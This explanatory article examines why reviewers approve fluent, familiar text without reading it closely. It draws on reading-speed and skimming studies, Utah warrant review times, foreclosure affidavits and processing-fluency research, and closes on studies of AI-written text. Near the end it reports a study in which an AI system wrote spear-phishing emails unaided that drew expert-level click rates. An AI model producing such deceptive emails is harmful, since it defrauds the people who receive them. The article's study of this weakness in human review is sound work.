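# Why reviewers approve fluent, familiar text without reading it closely

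## What is an approval workflow, and what counts as reading?

An approval workflow is a process in which an item takes effect only after a person has accepted it. The item may be a letter, an expense claim, a laboratory report, a change to a computer program, or a command to be run on a company's servers. The reviewer is the person who accepts, edits or rejects the item. Organisations add this step because a mistake is usually easier to fix before the item takes effect, and because they want a named person to answer for the result.

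An approval step works only when the reviewer takes in what the item contains. Reviewers with long queues often don't, especially when the items are fluent and resemble earlier ones. This problem existed before software could write. Language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text, have made it more pressing because they can draft faster than anyone can read.

### From draft to effect

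Suppose a customer asks a shop how to return a kettle. A junior employee drafts a 150-word reply that explains how to print a return label and says near the end that the customer has 30 days to return it. The shop's policy allows 14. The draft joins a queue with several hundred others. The reviewer opens it, sees the text beside a few buttons, and clicks "approve". The reply goes out, and the shop has promised the customer more time than its policy allows.

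Four easily confused numbers describe the review step. The approval rate is the share of items the reviewer accepts. Review time runs from opening an item to deciding on it. Error prevalence is the share of items in the queue that are faulty, and the catch rate is the share of those the reviewer corrects or rejects.

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. Suppose nine of the 300 drafts in a queue are faulty, an error prevalence of 3%. A reviewer who sends back exactly those nine has a catch rate of 100% and an approval rate of 97%. A colleague who approves every draft without opening it catches none of the faulty ones, yet has an approval rate only three points higher, at 100%. Someone who sends back nine drafts at random also has an approval rate of 97%, but catches an average of about 0.27 faulty drafts.

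The catch rate matters most, but computing it requires knowing which drafts were faulty, and real faults are discovered late, through complaints, or never. An organisation can get round this by placing known faults, called seeded errors, in the queue to see whether the reviewer finds them. Review time is much easier to measure because the software can log it, but it measures how long the draft stayed open, and the reviewer may have spent that time doing something else.

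### What one click can hide

The approval of the kettle reply could have come about in four quite different ways.

The reviewer may never have opened the draft, if the system lets her select several drafts and approve them together. She may have skimmed it, reading only enough to see that it was a polite reply about a return, with a label, and approved it on that basis. She may have read every line and still missed the fault, because 30 days is an ordinary return period and nothing in the sentence looks odd. Or she may have noticed the fault and approved the draft anyway, perhaps because she thought the shop would honour the longer period, assumed that the policy had changed, or still had 200 drafts to review.

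All four leave the same approval in the record but need different remedies. Requiring reviewers to open each item does not stop them from skimming. More time helps a reviewer who skims, but not a careful reader who has never seen the returns policy. She needs the policy next to the draft. Better reading would not help a reviewer who saw the problem and approved the draft anyway, because the problem is her incentives or her judgement.

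Review time only partly distinguishes these cases. An unopened draft has no review time, and four seconds is too short to read 150 words in full. Forty seconds is enough for a full reading, but the reviewer could also have skimmed the draft and then paused. Someone would have to ask her whether she noticed the 30 days, because review time can't show that.

"Reading" here means going through the whole text for its meaning. It doesn't require looking at every word. Proficient readers of English skip around a third of the words in ordinary reading, including about three-quarters of one- and two-letter words, according to earlier research summarised in *One page of text* (Strukelj and Niehorster, 2018). Reading in this sense is not enough for checking, which also involves comparing the text with something outside it, such as the policy.

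### How long a full reading takes

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the older textbook figure of 300 is at the top of the normal range. Even 238 may be too high for the general public, because most participants were university students. In one comparison that Brysbaert cites, students averaged 248 words a minute and a sample from outside the university averaged 218.

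The queue of 300 drafts, at 150 words each, contains 45,000 words, which would take about 189 minutes to read at the average speed. A reader at the fast end of the normal range would need two and a half hours, and one at the slow end more than four. These times don't include reading the customers' messages, checking the policy, or making the decision.

To read all 300 drafts in the queue in one hour, the reviewer would have to read 750 words a minute, spending 12 seconds on each draft. A draft takes about 38 seconds to read at normal speed, so in that hour she can either read 95 drafts and approve the other 205 unread, or skim all 300.

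The queue would probably take longer to read than estimated, because Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading. His figure of 238 words a minute is for people reading to understand or for pleasure, with no instruction to look for faults. Some older tests he reviews are closer to the reviewer's task. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students read paragraphs of about 52 words and had to mark the awkward word that spoiled each one. They read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those speeds, the queue would take roughly five to six hours.

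That comparison needs caution because the Minnesota paragraphs were at college level and a customer reply is not. On a similar test with easy texts, students reached about 309 words a minute. Speed seems to depend on how plainly the odd word stands out. The psychologist Miles Tinker objected to the harder tests because they forced students to trade speed against accuracy. Brysbaert takes this to suggest that the odd words were too hard to notice in normal reading. A plausible wrong number in a fluent reply is surely more like the odd words in the hard tests than those in the easy one.

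### What skimming costs

Practice is unlikely to let a reviewer read much faster without understanding less. In *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, Rayner, Schotter, Masson and colleagues (2016) reviewed the science of reading to see whether speed-reading courses work as promised. They concluded that speed trades off against accuracy, and that readers are unlikely to go from around 250 words a minute to 500–750 and still understand the text as well. The reviewer with one hour would have to read at the top of that range. Rayner and colleagues add that skimming gets people through a text faster with moderate comprehension, which is fine when they don't need to understand it thoroughly, but in an approval workflow they usually do.

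Skimmers lose some kinds of information more than others. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, gave students articles of a little over 3,000 words, adapted from *Scientific American*, and a time limit that required reading 600 words a minute to finish. Each student skimmed one whole article and, in the same amount of time, read the only available half of another straight through at normal speed. Afterwards the students judged 54 statements as true or false. The researchers had made the false statements by changing the meaning of true ones, as a wrong number would in an otherwise sound reply.

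A reviewer with one hour faces a similar choice between skimming all of the text and reading part of it properly. In the first experiment, 32 students recognised 83% of the true statements about important points after skimming and 67% after reading half. They wrongly accepted false statements at nearly the same rate (28% and 29%). Skimming gave no reliable advantage for minor details or for inferences that a reader had to draw from the text.

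Skimming also made the students more likely to answer "true", whether or not the statement was true. After skimming, they accepted 40% of the false statements about minor details, compared with 32% after reading half the article. If reviewers behave the same way, those who have seen only part of a text will lean towards approving it. However, this effect appeared in only two of the four experiments, and the students answered from memory, whereas a reviewer can look at the draft again.

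The advantage for main ideas disappeared when the comparison group read half of every paragraph instead of half the article, and again when the page layout made it hard to move around the text. Much of the benefit of skimming may come simply from spreading attention across the whole document. However, a later eye-movement analysis by Duggan and Payne, *Skim reading by satisficing*, found that skimmers could direct attention to the most important information, and that this improved their memory for the text.

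None of these comparisons measures how much people miss by skimming instead of reading the whole text, because the students in the other condition never saw half of the material. Older experiments by Michael Masson, which Duggan and Payne review, do provide evidence on this. Masson had people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds. As speed rose, their accuracy fell by about the same amount for important statements, unimportant ones and inferences. People remember details less well to begin with, so an equal drop leaves them remembering few of them.

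Strukelj and Niehorster ran the experiment with texts closest in length to the kettle reply. They had 60 Swedish adults read 146-word texts under different instructions, with no time limit, and answer five multiple-choice questions about each. When participants skimmed, they spent roughly 40% less time on the text than in regular reading, according to the statistical model's estimate, and scored about 0.7 points lower out of five. A reviewer with 12 seconds would have to cut her regular reading time by about two-thirds.

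They also tested the participants on texts that the participants had searched for spelling mistakes, though there were none. The participants took nearly 30% longer than in regular reading, on the same kind of estimate, and their comprehension scores still fell by about 0.7 points, as much as after skimming. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use review time to measure care. A reviewer who hunts for typos can spend a long time on a reply, go over every line, and understand its promises less well than someone who just read it.

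An error's position in the text may also affect whether a reviewer notices it. Duggan and Payne tracked eye movements in one experiment and found that skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, and more on the top of the page than on the bottom. They explain this as satisficing, or settling for good enough. The reader stays with a paragraph while it yields enough new information, then jumps to the start of the next. A reviewer who skims this way would be more likely to miss a wrong return period near the end of a reply. But skimmers spread their time evenly over the page on the much shorter texts in the Swedish study, so the pattern may not carry over to a 150-word draft.

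### Why a reviewer might read less closely

Lack of time explains some skimming, but reviewers also skim when they have time to read. Two possible reasons are processing fluency and habituation. Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. A reply that reads smoothly gives the reviewer little reason to slow down. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. After 199 replies about returns have caused no trouble, the reviewer reacts less to the two-hundredth than to the first.

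Three more terms apply only where an automated system is involved. Automation bias means giving the system's output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justify, as when the reviewer remembers the 14-day policy but believes the software's 30 days instead. Complacency means checking the system less often than its error rate calls for. Deliberate over-reliance means deciding to accept the system's drafts unchecked because the reviewer overestimates its reliability.

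Skimming requires none of these, nor does it require machine-written text. The students in Duggan and Payne's experiments skimmed articles that people had written, because they had too little time to cover the whole text any other way. A reviewer with 12 seconds per draft is in the same position whether a colleague or a language model wrote the reply. Her short review times on machine-written drafts therefore don't prove that she trusts the machine. To show that, one would have to give her human-written drafts of the same length and quality, with the same time to review them, and see whether she reads those more closely.

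## How often is text approved without a full reading?

One of the most detailed records of how long reviewers take comes from Utah, where judges use a computer system to approve or deny police requests for search warrants. de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 of these reviews, from March 2017 to January 2020. Half took 3 minutes and 3 seconds or less.

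A warrant request is handled much like the kettle reply in the shop's queue. A police officer drafts an affidavit (a sworn statement) from a template that supplies the common wording. The on-call judge gets an alert, opens the document and decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that someone committed a crime and that the search will find evidence of it. The stakes are far higher than in the shop, because an approval can let officers force their way into a home.

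### From opening to decision

Utah's system records when the officer submits a request, when the judge first opens it, and when the judge decides, all to the second. As far as de Figueiredo and colleagues know, no other state records when the judge opens a request.

Utah judges approved 3% of nearly 9,400 warrants, or roughly 280, within 30 seconds of opening them, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, which drew on a year of state data. An earlier Tribune editorial, *Getting a warrant should be harder than it is* (2018), counted only about two dozen approvals in under a minute among 8,400 warrants. The data available then ran from submission to approval, so they counted the time a request sat unopened as review. The state released opening times only later.

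In the full three-year record, the median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds. Judges made a quarter of their approvals in 1 minute and 37 seconds or less, and a tenth in 57 seconds or less. These times include clicking through the form and issuing the warrant, so judges spent even less time reading. The average review took about nine minutes because some requests stayed open for hours, so the median better reflects a typical review.

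Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, with a median of 6:54, even though a judge can deny a request as soon as one necessary element is missing but has to find all of them before approving it. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open a request expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. That is plausible, but a judge who denies a request also has to give a reason, and writing it may account for some of the extra time. Borderline requests probably take longer to think about, too.

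Judges approved just over 93% of requests on first submission and eventually approved 98%, counting resubmissions. Both figures exclude requests that officers withdrew. Maximo Langer points out in a review of the study for Jotwell, an online legal journal, that the first-submission rate is about 90% if withdrawn requests are included.

Warrant proceedings were also fast when the officer and the judge were in the same room, so electronic approval isn't the only explanation for the speed. In a study published in 1985, which de Figueiredo and colleagues summarise, researchers sat in on 84 of these in-person proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

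### Comparing length with time

De Figueiredo and colleagues counted the words in the approved affidavits to check whether three minutes was enough time to read one. The median length was 979 words. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, an affidavit of that length takes a little over four minutes to read, well above the median approval time.

Judges may read faster than most people, especially when they know the type of document. To allow for this, the researchers plotted each approved affidavit's length against its review time and drew lines for reading speeds of 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. If a point falls below the 650 line, even a judge reading at that speed could not have finished the affidavit. The 650 line is generous, since earlier research they cite found that people scanning a text only for particular words cover about 600 words a minute.

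Many approvals came too quickly for a judge to have read the whole affidavit even at 650 words a minute. The researchers call the share substantial but don't give a percentage. They conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved affidavits or didn't read them in full. That estimate seems to be based on a slower reading speed. Dividing the median length by the median approval time gives about 346 words a minute, so "at least half" looks right for someone who reads at about 350. The share would be smaller for a judge who could read legal text at 650.

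They also checked whether judges spent longer on longer affidavits. The correlation was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in length accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in review time. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that such a weak relationship suggests "a perfunctory reading".

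The correlation is less damning than it looks, because a few requests left open for hours can hide the relationship in all the others. The longest approval that the researchers kept in their data lasted 43 hours. When they used a statistical model to account for the judge, the district, the time of day and the type of crime, each extra 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review. So judges did, on average, spend more time on longer affidavits, but only enough to cover the extra text at scanning speed.

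### Do judges skip only the standard wording?

When the researchers presented early results, judges and academics objected that much of an affidavit doesn't need reading. An affidavit contains the facts of the case, but also an introduction, a description of what the police want to search or seize, an account of the officer's training and experience (the "hero statement"), and a formal request. A judge who has seen hundreds of hero statements can surely skip the next one. Judges added that some requests are simple, some repeat the facts of another request, and some are corrected versions of documents they have already read.

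De Figueiredo and colleagues tested these explanations one at a time. Warrants to take blood from suspected drunk drivers are short, urgent and nearly identical, and judges approved them faster, with a median of 1 minute 58 seconds. But these warrants were about a fifth of approvals, and leaving them out raised the overall median by only 21 seconds.

The researchers looked for near-duplicates by scoring every pair of approved affidavits, from 0 to 1, on how many words they shared. They excluded any affidavit that scored 0.9 or more against another. This removed nearly half the approvals, and the median fell slightly instead of rising. The affidavits with close matches tended to be longer, which may explain the fall. Counting only first submissions made almost no difference.

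| Approvals counted | Number | Median review time | Fastest tenth took at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29,809 | 2:50 | 0:57 |
| Drunk-driving warrants only | 6,256 | 1:58 | 0:47 |
| Without drunk-driving warrants | 23,553 | 3:11 | 1:02 |
| Without near-duplicates | 15,967 | 2:38 | 0:55 |
| First submissions only | 27,637 | 2:53 | 0:59 |

The objection about standard wording is stronger than the others. Removing the 188 words of the general template from every affidavit reduced the median length to 791 words. The researchers then used a language model to pick out only the facts of each case, which reduced the median to 465. A judge who went straight to the facts could read that many words in just under two minutes at an ordinary pace of 238 words a minute. That would leave almost a minute of the median approval time to decide.

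This defence doesn't cover the fastest approvals. A judge who approved a request in 57 seconds would have needed to read about 490 words a minute to finish 465 words of facts, with no time for anything else. The true speed would have to be higher, because the language model tended to miss factual passages and so undercounted the length of the sections. The correlation between length and time was also no stronger for the facts alone, at 0.066.

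The researchers looked separately at 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits weren't especially short. The median one had 1,008 words, including 438 words of facts, and the median review lasted 43 seconds. About half closely matched another affidavit, so the judge may already have read the same facts in a companion request. None of the judges' main explanations accounts for the remaining approvals, roughly 900 of them.

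One of the approvals that took a minute or less was for a nighttime search in which officers could enter without knocking. The affidavit justified the search with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts, and the judge approved the search in 46 seconds. To read the whole affidavit in that time, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute.

In another case, an officer seems to have filled in the form wrongly, entering "a rose gold iPhone" as the premises to search. The judge approved the request after 39 seconds. The warrant repeated that wording, so as written it covered anyone's rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. De Figueiredo and colleagues think the mistake was probably harmless, because the officer presumably knew which phone he wanted.

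The judges also differed greatly in speed and approval rate. Most had a median approval time of two to four minutes, but a few had medians of around one minute. In the most extreme districts, the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Approval rates ranged from nearly 100% to below 80%. Some of this variation may reflect different requests, since officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on shift, but gaps this large are hard to explain by the documents alone. Longer-serving judges were faster, by about 13 seconds for each year on the bench, which could mean that they had become more skilled or less careful.

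### What the Utah data leave open

Nobody knows how long a proper warrant review should take. The legal standard is low, and an experienced judge may recognise a sound request quickly. Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that he usually spent five to ten minutes on the documents, but his practice doesn't establish how long other judges should take. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no benchmark for review time and don't know what share of the requests deserved approval.

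They also had no text for the requests that judges denied or officers withdrew, because the courts didn't keep it. If the denied affidavits were much longer than the approved ones, their length could explain the extra four minutes.

The data come from one state and end in January 2020, so they can't show how judges work now. Members of the Utah judiciary questioned the study's conclusions in April 2026 (KSL NewsRadio, 2026). The researchers take the denials as evidence that judges read closely enough to stop some weak requests, and they don't accuse the judges of approving every request automatically. They blame the working conditions more than the judges. A judge on a warrant shift also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, and can be woken for any of them.

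### Foreclosure affidavits and software licences

The evidence from the 2010 foreclosure scandal is the signers' own testimony. In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home, and an employee of the company handling the loan swears an affidavit about the debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, testified in a Maine case that year that he signed thousands of documents a month without reading every part of them or checking the attached exhibits. Someone who signs 5,000 documents in a 160-hour working month has less than two minutes for each.

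Stephan wasn't an isolated case. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, published in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking regulators, examined 14 mortgage companies and about 2,800 foreclosure files. It found that employees had often signed affidavits without personally checking the facts they swore to. A Utah judge can argue that skipping the hero statement is sensible, but these employees had a clearer duty, because the affidavits stated that the signer had personal knowledge of the contents.

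Shoppers accept software licences with even less reading. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those few read at most a small part of it. The first result doesn't depend on an assumed reading speed, because a shopper who never opened the page can't have read it there.

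The licence figures are only partly comparable to workplace review. A shopper can't change a licence's terms, so she gains little by reading them, and nobody employs her to find faults. A judge, however, can refuse a warrant, and the law depends on judges doing so when the evidence is weak. The figures are best treated as an extreme case of what people do when reading takes effort and brings them almost no benefit.

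### What a timestamp can prove

Review time limits how much the reviewer could have read in that sitting. It is practically impossible, for example, to read 2,700 words in full in 46 seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a full reading, because a request can stay open while nobody is reading it. One denied request in Utah stayed open for 126 days.

Two things can undermine the upper limit. The reviewer may have learned the contents some other way, for instance from a companion request or a conversation with the officer. The recorded time may also be too short. Some Utah judges reported that the software had logged them out mid-review, which would have shortened their recorded times if the clock restarted when they logged back in. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they admit that their copy of the data probably wouldn't have revealed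 it.

A timestamp also can't show that a decision was wrong. In the foreclosure files, employees had sworn to debts without checking them, but the regulators found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. They also found some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a trial repayment plan. Most of the unread affidavits may have been right about the debt, but a court could not use the signatures to identify the exceptions.

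Mistakenly approved warrants seldom come to light. Blanch had seen two challenges to probable cause in six years as a judge, and a person whose home the police search without finding anything may never have a chance to challenge the warrant in court. De Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of 231 approved warrants and found several with little or no basis for probable cause, but they don't give an error rate. To estimate one, other judges would have to reread a random sample of all requests without knowing the first decision, and Utah's courts could supply only the approved ones.

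## Why do errors pass in text that reads easily?

Reviewers can miss errors even in text they read in full. The reviewer in the shop could read the whole kettle reply and still approve the 30 days. Processing fluency is one possible explanation.

The explanation has three steps. A grammatical reply in plain words takes the reviewer little effort to read. She treats the ease as a sign that the reply is correct or well written, probably without noticing. Since nothing feels wrong, she stops before comparing the 30 days with the policy. Psychologists have tested the second step many times, and the results mostly support it, though the effect can be very small. They have much less evidence that easy reading makes people stop checking early, and most of it comes from tasks that only partly resemble approving a draft.

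### Ease as a sign of truth

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz used colour to make statements easier or harder to read without changing what they claimed. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Blue and red statements were easy to see, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

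The colour of a sentence is unrelated to where Osorno is, so the students must have been responding to something other than the facts. But the effect was small, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations) of 0.13.

Repeating a statement has a larger effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies in which people rated how true trivia statements were, some of which they had seen before. Ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations from the first encounter to the second. Repeated statements were rated 0.50 standard deviations higher than new ones.

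If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 means a randomly chosen repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 64% of the time. For the colour effect, the figure is about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The larger figure can't be attributed entirely to easy reading. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but it may also leave the reader with a vague memory of having learned it somewhere. The estimate could also be too high if journals favoured positive results. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) cite that concern as one reason for a new analysis of 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

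Text that is easy to read can also seem good, whether or not it seems true. In their review, *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) note that people prefer things that are easy to perceive. A reviewer who asks whether a draft is "fine" may be judging the writing and the facts together.

These effects may be weaker in a review queue than in the laboratory. According to the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, ease of reading matters most when it is unexpected. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes the typical case as an easy statement that follows several difficult ones. If the hypothesis is right, a reviewer with 300 equally polished drafts has little reason to find any one of them especially convincing.

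### The wrong name in the question

Most of the students couldn't have known whether an obscure city was in Chile, but the reviewer knows the returns policy or can look it up. Other research shows how people miss errors that contradict what they already know.

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, most people answer "two". They know the story is about Noah, but they don't notice the wrong name. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this error, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. People make it even when they have an incentive to answer correctly, so lack of effort doesn't fully explain it.

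An error passes only if the wrong word fits its surroundings. People miss the error in a question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark because Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure. Few would miss it if the question named Napoleon. But the resemblance can be superficial. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon, even though they know he was a jazz musician and he has little in common with Neil Armstrong apart from the surname.

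Fernanda Ferreira, Karl Bailey and Vittoria Ferraro argued more broadly in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002) that readers often work out the meaning of a sentence only well enough for what they are trying to do. Someone answering the ark question needs a number, and "animals", "ark" and a biblical name are enough to retrieve it without checking who built the ark.

This may best describe what happens with the kettle reply. The customer asked how to return a kettle, and the draft explains how, offers a label and gives a return period of thirty days. Thirty days fits where a return period belongs, just as Moses fits where a biblical figure belongs. A reviewer who asks whether the draft answers the customer can correctly decide that it does without checking the number.

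A reviewer should be better at catching errors than someone answering the ark question, because her job is to look for them. The person answering the question is trying to come up with a number, and the error is hidden in an assumption. How much better the reviewer does depends on whether she reads the draft to check it or only to understand it, and a fluent draft is easy to understand without checking it.

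### Does harder reading make people more careful?

If ease makes people stop checking, awkward print should make them check for longer. Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz tested this in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008) by printing the ark question in either a clear font or a hard-to-read one. Nearly nine in ten people fell for it in the clear font, compared with about half in the difficult one. This is some of the most direct evidence for the last step of the explanation, but it comes from small groups of students.

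Hard-to-read fonts don't seem to help people solve trick maths problems, in which the obvious answer is wrong. An earlier study found that they helped students, but Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. The fonts slowed people down a little, but there was little sign that they made people think more analytically.

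This result undermines the general idea that difficult print makes people think more carefully, which was the reason for expecting the ark result. It doesn't directly refute Song and Schwarz, because maths problems aren't misleading questions. Giving reviewers an ugly font would slow them down, but it might not help them catch more errors.

### Fluent mistranslations

Font and colour change how a sentence looks, but the concern with polished drafts is their wording. Machine translation is a closer test because it can turn a clear original into a smooth sentence with a different meaning.

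Older, statistical translation systems assembled sentences from fragments and often produced garbled ones. The neural systems that replaced them from about 2016 wrote much more naturally. Marianna Martindale, Marine Carpuat and colleagues compared the two across six language pairs in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (2019) and found that the neural systems were consistently more prone to errors that read well but had the wrong meaning. Improving a system's overall quality, for example by adapting it to the subject matter, made such errors less common.

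*Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat, measured how people's trust in a translation system changed after they saw bad output mixed in with good. Clumsy translations with the right meaning damaged trust badly, while fluent translations with the wrong meaning did much less damage, even though acting on a wrong meaning is worse than putting up with poor grammar.

Correcting machine translations is even closer to review work, because the person has the original next to the draft. In *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators* (2019), Masaru Yamada found that neural output needed fewer changes than the older statistical output, but its errors were more like those a person would make, and the students found them harder to correct.

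Current language models translate far better than the systems of 2018, so the old error rates are a poor guide to theirs. Readers have changed less than the systems have. The students had everything they needed to find the errors and still missed some, which suggests that putting the policy beside the kettle reply would help the reviewer but not guarantee that she spots the 30 days.

### Is AI text actually easier to read?

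Readers tend to find AI-generated text easier to read than human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of roughly 100-word passages. A human wrote one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o wrote the other by continuing the same source text. The participants found the human passage easier to read in only about 30% of pairs.

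Participants also tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one, which was usually wrong. Among those who got no feedback, the odds of correctly identifying the human author were nearly eight times higher when the human passage seemed easier. This group was right only 55% of the time overall and made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. The experiment shows people treating ease as evidence of human authorship when it wasn't, but it didn't test whether they would have missed factual errors.

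A text can feel easy without being quick to read. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles while keeping the facts. They then estimated reading times with a second model they had trained on recordings of people's eye movements. The rewrites took an estimated 115.6 seconds to read, compared with 117.1 for the originals, an average saving of 1.19% per article. They saved time because they were 2.66% shorter, even though the estimated time per word was 1.57% higher.

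The wording of the rewrites pulled in two directions. Their words were longer and less common, which usually slows readers down, but also easier to predict from the words before them, which usually speeds readers up. (Readers are more likely to skip predictable words altogether, a point that matters more for familiar text.)

All these reading times are predictions, and no one read the articles for the study. The model's typical error for a single text was about 15 milliseconds a word, while the originals and the rewrites differed by only 3.5 milliseconds a word. Averaging hundreds of pairs can reveal a difference that small, but only if the model is equally accurate for human and AI text, which Cekini and colleagues didn't test with real readers. Their result gives no reason to think reviewers can safely go through AI drafts much faster than human ones.

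Readable AI text may make people do less work on it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had 297 people with a computing background edit abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research papers. Some received the published abstracts and others versions written by GPT-4o. All participants could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted an abstract they had edited.

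Among participants who didn't know where the text came from, those editing AI abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters on average than those editing human ones. They also rated the abstracts as more readable (73.0 out of 100, compared with 67.9) and were slightly more confident in their edited versions. Higher readability ratings, more confidence and less editing together closely match the fluency explanation.

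The link between readability and confidence is less certain than it appears. When Hazra and colleagues accounted for readability in their statistical model, the extra confidence attached to AI text fell by nearly half and was no longer statistically significant. When they also accounted for gender and education, most of that drop disappeared. Participants also rated readability after editing, so those who already felt confident may have given higher ratings.

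Lighter editing wasn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers had not planted errors in the abstracts, and reviewers accepted 71% of the edited abstracts that began as AI text and 73% of those that began as human text. Unlike participants overall, those with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI prose, while others mistake its smoothness for quality.

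Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, came closer to testing whether people catch errors. They asked 81 people without expert knowledge of the topics to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The false summaries were as polished as the true ones, and one described silk production under an invented "Hua Dynasty". When given only the text, participants rated the false summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

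This evidence is weaker than it looks because each topic appeared in only some of the conditions. Among the summaries without a label, the true one was about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk and matcha tea, so participants may simply have found quantum computing harder to believe. Zhang and colleagues also had no clumsy summaries for comparison, so they can't say how much the fluent writing contributed. People who know little about silk might have accepted the Hua Dynasty even in clumsy prose.

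Reviewers may rely more on polish when they are tired or the task is difficult. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed but wrong answers pass. They also often confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. Both the tasks and the rating forms changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

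### When is ease a fair guide?

Paying attention to how easily a text reads is reasonable when easy text is more likely to be accurate, as may have been the case for much of a reviewer's career. A colleague who writes a muddled reply may well have misunderstood the policy or written in a hurry.

People seem to learn from experience to trust statements that are easy to process. *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports three experiments on the idea that we trust such statements because they tend to be true in everyday life. In one, participants first went through training that changed the usual link between ease and truth. Afterwards, they judged easy statements less likely to be true, the reverse of the normal effect. In another, participants who had learned to distrust clear colours also distrusted statements that were easy because they had seen them before.

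Of the 300 drafts in the shop's queue, nine are faulty. Suppose 30 of the drafts are clumsy, and six of the faulty ones are among them. Then one in five clumsy drafts is faulty, compared with one in 90 of the others. A reviewer who reads only the clumsy drafts closely can catch two-thirds of the faults with a tenth of the close reading.

Now the shop has a language model tidy up every draft before review, without checking the facts. The nine faults are still there, but nothing in the wording marks them. If the reviewer picks 30 drafts to read closely, they will include 0.9 faulty ones on average. Her catch rate could fall from 67% to 10%, even though her habits haven't changed and the drafts are no less accurate.

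Zhang and colleagues explain this loss with an idea from economics, that a signal of competence is informative only while it is harder for incompetent people to produce. Polished prose used to require education and effort, so it was a rough signal of competence, as an expensive qualification can be. Once anyone can produce it with almost no effort, it no longer helps readers tell careful writers from careless ones.

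### Fraud without the spelling mistakes

Fraudulent messages are the best-known case. For years, the standard advice on phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or handing over information) was to watch for bad spelling and odd phrasing. An employee who approves invoices or payment changes could reject some frauds from these signs without investigating the request.

Language models make that advice much less useful. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers. Generic phishing emails had a 12% click rate, while emails by human experts and emails that an AI system produced without human help each had a 54% click rate.

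The expert and AI emails differed from the generic ones in wording, but they were also personalised, so the experiment can't show how many people would have clicked on a personalised email full of mistakes. It also shows that skilled people could already write convincing fraudulent emails. AI makes such emails easy to produce, so an employee can expect them even when the target is too minor to be worth an expert's time.

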